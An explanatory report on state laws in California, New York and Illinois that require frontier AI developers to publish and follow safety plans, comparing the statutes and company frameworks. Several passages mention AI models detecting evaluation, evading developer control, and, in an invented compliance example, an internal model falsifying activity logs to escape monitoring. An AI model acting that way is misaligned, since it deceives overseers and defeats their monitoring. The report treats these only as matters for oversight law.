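# Safety-plan mandates for frontier AI developers and how they fare when governments change

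## What a safety-plan mandate is

A safety-plan mandate is a law that requires the developers of the most capable AI models to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it, follow it and renew it at set intervals. The law sets the deadlines and the topics the plan must cover, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and which precautions to take. California became the first US state to enact such a law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed.

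Several of the companies these laws cover had published their own safety policies before any legislature required them. The laws turn this voluntary practice into a duty that depends on who is in office. Legislators can amend the duty, attorneys general decide whether to sue, and the federal government can displace state law.

### Three ways to regulate a hazard

A government can limit bacteria in ground beef in three ways. It can prescribe the means, by ordering every meat plant to install a certain kind of chiller and clean its grinders on a fixed schedule (technology-based regulation). It can prescribe the result, by setting a maximum level of *Salmonella* in the meat (performance-based regulation). Or it can require each plant to work out where contamination could enter, choose its own controls, write them down and keep to them (management-based regulation). Coglianese and Lazer (2003)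 use these terms in *Management-Based Regulation*, which sets out a general theory of when the third, planning approach works.

American meat plants work under a planning rule that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing and find the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce them. For each point, the plant sets a limit, a way to check it and a correction for when it is breached, and keeps records that inspectors can read. The plant chooses the limits and needs no advance approval. The department also tests for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* against fixed standards, so one regime can combine limits chosen by the plant with standards set by the government.

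All three have appeared in proposals for AI. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prescribed a means by requiring developers to build in a full shutdown capability. The version of New York's RAISE Act that reached the governor in 2025 set an outcome rule by prohibiting the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from autumn 2025, describes both provisions. SB 53 relies on planning. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis for legislators, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

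SB 53 is officially titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but it requires more than disclosure. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish rules that make information public for its own sake from rules that use disclosure to change how managers behave. They count the second kind as an elementary form of management-based regulation. The full form also makes firms develop plans and procedures from what they learn. SB 53 belongs with the full form because a large developer must implement its plan and comply with it as well as publish it.

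### Why lawmakers choose planning

In Coglianese and Lazer's theory, the choice of rule depends on what the government can find out at reasonable cost. If it can measure results cheaply, it can require certain results and let firms find the cheapest way to achieve them. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, it can identify a good method and require that. The case for requiring plans is strongest when neither condition holds, because the firm then knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and a planning rule uses that knowledge.

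Frontier AI easily fits the first half of this description. Lawmakers are trying to prevent events that are rare or have never happened, so a low count of disasters is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Model tests could provide better evidence, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described current evaluation techniques as nascent and ad hoc, and noted that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year for the same reason. Outsiders also see little of what developers do. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard cited in the California report, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

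The second half fits AI less well. Coglianese and Lazer had in mind rules that cover thousands of dissimilar sites; one federal chemical-safety rule applied to more than 25,000. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a regulator could in principle study each of them closely. The stronger argument in AI is that the technology changes over time. Developers had relied mainly on larger training runs to improve performance, but between the SB 1047 veto in September 2024 and the California report nine months later, they began to improve it by using more computing power while a model runs. A detailed technical standard from 2024 could have failed to cover this method. The small number of firms also weakens a common excuse for not reviewing plans in advance, which is that there are too many to read.

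Requiring a firm to plan does not by itself make it carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer model planning and carrying out the plan as two stages. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only after planning. Without regulation, it plans if the expected value of *M* exceeds *C*, and then carries out the plan if *M* is positive. The government can add an expected penalty *P*₁ for failing to plan and another, *P*₂, for planning but not following through.

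In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a precaution that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm does better not to plan. A law that enforces plans without requiring them can therefore discourage firms from writing any. Coglianese and Lazer think firms most often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to follow through, in which case the government must enforce both. SB 53 requires firms both to plan and to follow through.

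The standard worry about all such laws is that firms will write plans without changing what they do. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm can treat planning as a "paper exercise" to avoid measures that would be effective but expensive. The expertise that makes the firm the right party to write the plan also lets it leave out hazards that no inspector would spot. Regulators would struggle to object, because they know too little to prescribe means or results, and this also makes it hard for them to judge good management. More detailed requirements would help inspectors but reduce the flexibility that justified planning. Bommasani and colleagues report a related criticism of disclosure rules, "transparency washing", in which firms publish information instead of changing their conduct. They propose making the information public, so that journalists and researchers can use it as well as officials,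 and deciding beforehand how it will be analysed.

### Which models, developers and risks

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text of California's statute. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

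A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must write and follow a safety plan; smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. The revenue test is based on who can bear the cost, and it is only loosely related to danger. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may call for further legislation.

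*Catastrophic risk* has two parts, and both must be present. The first is scale: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second is the way the harm comes about. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
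- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes lawful federal government activity and information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form. Because it requires a single incident, it also leaves out harm that builds up through many small events, such as biased decisions or ordinary fraud, however large the total.

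### From company policies to state laws

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Each set out capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests to detect them, and safeguards the company would apply if a model had them. Such documents are *company frameworks*, which a developer writes voluntarily and can rewrite.

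On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to publish such documents by the French summit in February 2025. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by the month of the deadline. The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and give public reasons when its approach changed. The companies also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below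 the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

California's route to a binding rule began in September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He then asked three scholars for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the resulting report under the three scholars' leadership, and it appeared on June 17, 2025. It offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and takes no position on any bill. Its historical cases include tobacco and oil companies that knew more about the harm from their products than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these cases that governments should draw on industry's expertise but have independent parties check its claims. They recommend public disclosure of safety practices,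 outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. They also argue that policy should give developers reason to follow the safety frameworks they had already published.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The legislature cited the expert report in its findings. It described company frameworks as an established industry practice but found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The law's term for the required plan is *frontier AI framework*, and a company may use one document for both purposes or keep two.

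SB 53 includes much of the Seoul list, such as thresholds, mitigations, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the use of outside assessors. It does not turn the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model into a general duty, but a developer that writes that promise into its own framework must comply with it for as long as it stays there.

New York and Illinois came next. New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when Newsom signed SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, also effective at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster identified it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Outside these states, more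 companies adopted frameworks without being required to. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

### Changes of government and the meaning of durability

In this report, a *change of government* means that a new president, governor, prime minister, attorney general or legislative majority takes office. The definition includes attorneys general because California's attorney general brings the lawsuits that enforce SB 53. It doesn't cover a sitting government changing its mind, as when Governor Newsom vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another a year later.

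*Durability* is whether a mandate keeps its legal force, its strictness and its enforcement over time. These can come apart:

- Legal force fails when a court strikes down a demanding law, or a federal statute displaces it, while the state's enforcement staff stand ready to act.
- Strictness fails when legislators trim the required contents of a plan, or developers rewrite their plans to promise less, while the law stays in force and officials enforce what remains.
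- Enforcement fails when a new attorney general brings no cases under a law whose text nobody has touched.

Enforcement is the easiest of these for a new government to change, since it may take no vote or public announcement. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are expected penalties, so each depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. An official who stops checking for violations can bring both close to zero. Coglianese and Lazer assume that government wants the socially best result, and they do not consider what happens when one government wants a rule enforced and its successor does not. Judging by their model, developers would probably keep the precautions that serve their own interests, such as protecting model weights from thieves, but might drop those that cost them more than they return, such as delaying a profitable release.

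## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require, and by when

California's SB 53 puts nearly all of its planning duties in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois later copied most of the section almost word for word, so understanding California's text means understanding much of the other two laws.

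### What the plan must describe

The plan must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The table shows what the statute specifies for each topic and what it leaves open.

| Topic | What the statute fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | The plan covers national and international standards and industry best practice | Which ones to adopt, and how closely to follow them |
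| 2. Risk thresholds | The thresholds serve to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it | Where each threshold lies, how to test for it, whether to have several tiers |
| 3. Mitigations | They respond to the results of the threshold assessments | Which precautions to take, and how much risk may remain |
| 4. Release decisions | A review of the assessments and mitigations forms part of any decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | What counts as "adequate" or "extensive", and who decides |
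| 5. Outside assessment | The topic includes third-party assessment of both the risks and the mitigations | Whom to hire and for what, and arguably whether to hire anyone |
| 6. Updates | The plan gives any criteria that trigger an update, and explains how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report | The criteria themselves |
| 7. Security of model weights | Protection covers unreleased weights, against insiders as well as outsiders | The level of protection |
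| 8. Critical safety incidents | The plan covers both identifying incidents and responding to them | How to monitor, and what the response is |
| 9. Internal governance | The practices ensure that the company carries out the other processes | Structure, staffing and authority |
| 10. Internal use | The risks include a model getting round the company's oversight | Tests, and limits on use |

The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" using third parties, but does not require it to use any. A company that said its own staff do all the testing, and explained why, would probably have covered the topic. The same reading works for standards, but it is harder to apply to mitigations because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic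 risks". A document with no mitigation in it would not meet that definition.

Under the tenth topic, a company that uses an unreleased model for its own research must plan for the chance that the model evades oversight, even if the company never sells access to it.

### Reviews, reports and redactions

The developer must review its plan at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", which leaves the developer to judge whether anything needs to change. A review that changes nothing produces no public document. It is also unclear whether the state could punish a developer for skipping a review. The penalty clause covers missing or non-compliant documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to comply with the developer's own plan. Skipping a review would violate the plan if the plan promised one, which is likely because the sixth topic concerns how the developer revisits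 its plan.

A developer that makes a material modification to its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The rule applies whether the change tightens or loosens the plan. A change can take effect before the public learns of it, and no official has to approve it. The statute doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under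 its plan. It can include all this in the system card or model card it already publishes. The developer decides what the assessments contain, and it may report that no outside evaluators took part. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment and requires no report.

Large frontier developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The developer decides how deep the assessment goes.

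Frontier developers may not make any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their plans. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Developers may redact published documents when "necessary" to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The developer first judges what is necessary, and the statute has no procedure for the public to contest that judgement.

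### Whether a weak plan can comply

Suppose a developer publishes a plan with one threshold for biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can lead a person with no scientific training through every step of making and releasing one. The company's own staff test for this with a fixed set of written questions. If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds a filter that blocks some answers and releases the model anyway. It sets similarly high thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control. No outsider takes part, and one executive approves each release. The plan covers each remaining topic in a paragraph, and the company does everything the plan describes.

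This plan is poor because it ignores help to people who already have some training and so need less help to succeed. But section 22757.12 doesn't plainly forbid it, because the section sets no maximum level of risk and no minimum quality of testing. The legislature seems to have understood this, since the act's findings state an intent to create transparency and add that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". None of the act's operative provisions imposes a general duty to take such care.

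Some of the wording limits how weak a plan can be. The most useful is in the second topic, which ties thresholds to capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined that risk to include expert-level assistance with a weapon, regardless of how much training the recipient has. California's attorney general could therefore argue that the invented biological threshold misses part of the risk it is supposed to detect. The penalty clause also refers to a "compliant document", so a plan that named a topic without describing any approach to it could be challenged. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

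The ban on misleading statements also restrains the developer. The company can publish a weak plan, but it can't call it rigorous or describe a model as low-risk when its own tests suggest otherwise. These provisions work better against empty or dishonest plans than against weak ones, and a court might well accept a high threshold that the developer had explained in good faith.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes slightly further than California's law by requiring the plan to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten topics. A paragraph on each topic might satisfy only California's law, but a long and precise account of weak safeguards could satisfy both.

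All three states penalize developers that fail to comply with their own plans. A company that promises more therefore gives the attorney general more to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise only what it is sure to do.

### How the three laws compare

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole operative article and adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Illinois's SB 315 is formally called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table compares the current versions of the three statutes.

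| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; plan duties only if revenue, affiliates included, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; some academic research exempt | Same thresholds |
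| Contents of the plan | Ten topics, and how the developer "approaches" them | Same topics, "in detail", and how the developer "handles" them | Same topics and verb as California |
| Renewal of the plan | Review every year; publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Transparency report | At or before release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
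| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule the state agency agrees to |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years or sooner if its information materially changes or ownership of the model passes to someone else | Same, but renewed every year |
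| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later |
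| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | Same as New York |
| Receiving authority | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
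| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plan and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has broader rulemaking powers than its Californian counterpart. It can adopt rules to implement the whole act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their plans. The only regulations SB 53 mentions for California's emergency office concern which federal reporting rules to accept in place of the state's own.

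Registration also gives New York and Illinois leverage that California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, and it must pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. The requirement is weaker than a safety licence, because the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and neither statute lets officials refuse a filing over a weak safety plan.

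In Illinois, the duty to write and follow a safety plan begins only in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that certain duties, including audits, do not phase in until then. The audits test whether a developer has complied with the act's framework and reporting duties. The transparency report is required from the law's first year, even though a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under a plan it need not have until 2028. In practice, this gap matters little for a company that already has a plan for California.

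**Which events count as incidents.** All three statutes define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

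The definition is narrower than the name suggests. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under these provisions until somebody got hurt. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm, and it depends on a judgement that the developer makes first. A model's escape from its developer's control would fall outside all four kinds if it involved no deception or injury.

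California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start that period, so a company can't wait for its investigation to finish before reporting.

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual sales for a company just over the revenue threshold. The statutes don't specify whether a plan that stays unpublished for a month is one violation or many. A New York bill proposed in November 2026 would settle this with fines of up to $1 million per day for a first violation and $3 million per day for later ones, as PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reported. The bill would also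 require annual outside audits.

The main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but these clauses set no fine for them if they don't.

**Where federal rules could take over**

California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that opts in then satisfies the state's reporting duty by meeting the federal one. Illinois's provision is broader. Its agency must designate qualifying federal rules, which have to include equivalent independent audits, and a developer that meets them counts to that extent as complying with the whole act. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so federal officials could displace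 some of a developer's duties in California through a contract, without Congress passing a law.

### A calendar for an invented developer

Alder AI is an invented company that trained its first frontier model in 2025 and operates in all three states. Its revenue was below $500 million in 2025 and $650 million in 2026. It releases a new model on March 16, 2027 and adopts a rewritten safety plan on June 10. At 9 a.m. on September 14, staff find that a model used internally has falsified activity logs to escape monitoring. They immediately conclude that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but that nobody is in imminent danger.

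All three laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so Alder, whose revenue passes $500 million during 2026, becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027. Until then it has only California's lighter duties, such as the basic transparency report and the 15-day incident report. California and New York allow no grace period, so Alder has to write its plan in 2026, before its final accounts for the year are ready.

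Neither the California nor the Illinois statute gives a first due date for the internal-use summaries, so the calendar counts every three months from January 1 in both states. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance from New York's regulator requires each summary within 30 days after the calendar quarter ends. The calendar assumes that Alder assesses internal use every quarter, files its disclosure statements on January 1 and gets no extension for weekends or holidays.

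| Due date | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Publish the plan | Publish the plan; file the disclosure statement | File the disclosure statement and pay the fee |
| March 16 | Publish the transparency report, with risk summaries | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
| April 1 | Internal-use summary | | Internal-use summary |
| April 30 | | Internal-use summary for the first quarter | |
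| July 1 | Internal-use summary | | Internal-use summary |
| July 10 | Publish the rewritten plan and a justification | Same | Same, on a cautious reading |
| July 30 | | Internal-use summary for the second quarter | |
| September 17, 9 a.m. | | Report the incident to DIGIT | Report the incident to the emergency agency and the attorney general |
| September 29 | Report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services | | |
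| October 1 | Internal-use summary | | Internal-use summary |
| October 30 | | Internal-use summary for the third quarter | |
| January 1, 2028 | Internal-use summary | | Internal-use summary; renew the disclosure statement; publish the plan under the new duty; audit duty begins |
| January 30, 2028 | | Internal-use summary for the fourth quarter | |
| June 10, 2028 | Complete the yearly review | Same | Same |
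| January 1, 2029 | | Renew the disclosure statement | Renew the disclosure statement again |

New York also bills large developers for a share of its costs, on dates the department sets. The March release does not require a new disclosure statement in New York or Illinois, because the statement describes the company and not its models.

The July 10 entry for Illinois is uncertain. The 30-day rule has no separate start date, which suggests it applies from January 2027, but the duty to have a plan starts a year later. Alder loses nothing by treating the rule as binding, since publishing the plan once on its website can satisfy all three states. The June rewrite can also count as the yearly review if Alder reviewed the whole plan. If it revised only a part, the safer date for the next review is January 1, 2028, a year after the first plan appeared.

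Alder's duty to hire an auditor begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The 90 days would end on April 1, 2027, so the 2028 date applies. Illinois sets no deadline for the first audit report. Once Alder receives the report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

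Slightly different facts would change the deadlines. If staff had good reason on September 14 to believe that a reportable deception had occurred, but confirmed it only on September 20, Alder would still have to report to New York and Illinois by September 17. It could argue that California's 15 days ran from September 20, making that report due on October 5. If the model had put lives in imminent danger, Alder would have had 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. That alert does not replace New York's 72-hour report, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) noted, citing the regulator's official page.

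The public may hear nothing about the incident for months. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only anonymized, combined information once a year. California's and New York's reports due on January 1, 2028 could be the first to include Alder's incident, if officials have reviewed it by then. Illinois's first report is due a year later.

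## How company safety frameworks meet the legal duty

Before SB 53 became law, the largest developers' safety frameworks covered much of what it requires under its ten topics. Most of these frameworks tie safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can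 find unknown flaws in secure software, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

A developer can't safely test whether its model would help someone release a pathogen, so it relies on proxies such as written questions and simulated tasks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, describes how it uses them. OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the scores with preset levels. A low score can help rule out that the model has crossed a threshold. Because a high score doesn't prove that it has, OpenAI also looks at stronger evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out the capability, before making an overall judgement. It treats a single result as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later get more out of the same model.

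In August 2026 this procedure affected Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra's preliminary results were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. Although it had not made a final classification, the company introduced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model weights, and paused any Astra work that did not meet the new security rules. The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI developed the model before any decision about release. But OpenAI judged the test results itself and could also change the threshold. That same month it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

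Other developers' frameworks differ mainly in what follows when a model crosses a threshold. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared their wording:

- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025 the company added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.
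- Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) permits the release of a model that crosses its "high" threshold only if strong evidence shows that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The consequence listed in the previous version was "Do not release".
- xAI's framework (June 2026) commits the company to judging whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin for safety. The previous version had a numerical limit: a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.
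- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets thresholds for capabilities such as producing novel biological weapons and automating AI research. It also commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which sets out the dangers of its models, its safeguards and the evidence for both.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic cover the ten topics

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a legal plan separate from their company framework. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major developer to detail its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. Until then, the Preparedness Framework was the only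 OpenAI document of this kind in Zhu's collection.

The table compares what each company's own framework covered in mid-2025 with what its compliance document added.

| SB 53 topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | Partly covered; added references to ISO 42001 and the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Already covered for security |
| 2. Risk thresholds | Already covered for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement; added broader tiers for loss of control | Already covered for weapons and automated AI research; added tiers for cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control |
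| 3. Mitigations | Already covered | Already covered |
| 4. Release decisions | Already covered | Already covered |
| 5. Outside assessment | Already covered, as an option | Already covered, including security audits |
| 6. Updates | Already published a change log; added a 30-day deadline for publishing material changes with reasons | Same |
| 7. Security of model weights | Already covered | Already covered |
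| 8. Critical safety incidents | Added a process for deciding which events the company must report | Added a description of how the company responds to incidents |
| 9. Internal governance | Already covered; added which legal entity is responsible for compliance | Already covered |
| 10. Internal use | Partly covered, through safeguards during development; added the risk that a model gets round oversight | Partly covered, through limits on training; added tiers for sabotage |

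Anthropic and OpenAI each had an approach to managing risk before SB 53, and their additions are mostly procedural, such as deadlines and incident reporting. The most substantial addition is a wider range of risks, partly because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and loss of control. Both compliance documents also serve other rules, and both address harmful manipulation, which is a category in the EU's code but not in SB 53. Anthropic has early-stage tiers for manipulation, while OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not yet defined any tiers.

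OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons applies when a model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known threat. This is stricter than a threshold that counts only help to people with no training. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so it can't discount it because other chatbots now offer the same.

Both companies also make promises that go beyond the law. When OpenAI (2026) announced the compliance document, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said some of its internal practices exceed legal requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several of these practices. The company writes safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another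 before public release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their containment.

Anthropic's main commitment beyond what SB 53 requires is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety projects with target dates. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, the power to approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports (Anthropic, 2026). SB 53 does not require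 outside approval of reviewers.

### Why the law encourages vague or separate plans

SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own safety plans, so each definite promise in a plan carries a legal risk. Suppose a company considers promising that outsiders will test every model before release. If it puts that promise in the plan the law requires and later skips a test to meet a launch date, it faces a penalty and the publicity of a lawsuit. It can avoid this by writing that it "may" use outside testers. It can also make the definite promise in a separate document labeled voluntary, and get some of the credit without risking the penalty.

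SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary document, because the law's ban on misleading statements applies wherever a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could violate the ban by making a promise it never meant to keep, but probably not by later dropping a promise it made sincerely.

OpenAI's compliance document shows both responses. OpenAI says the document aims to meet "baseline legal requirements", and its legal department oversees updates. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts and applies mitigations "as appropriate". The document's one firm rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and the document does not specify which safeguards each risk tier triggers.

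Zhu's comparison includes a similar example from Anthropic. The company's May 2025 policy described security audits in some detail, including independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling of how well its controls worked, and tests by renowned experts. Anthropic left this out of the 2026 policy. The nearest equivalent is in its compliance framework, where it promises that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". A court could enforce that promise, but a breach would be much harder to prove than under the more detailed 2025 wording.

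The law is probably not the only cause of vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve frameworks before SB 53 took effect and found that most already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Developers also had practical reasons to avoid firm commitments, since they were planning for capabilities that did not yet exist. SB 53 adds a legal reason and means it matters which document a developer puts its commitments in.

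### Anthropic's compliance framework and its dropped pause commitment

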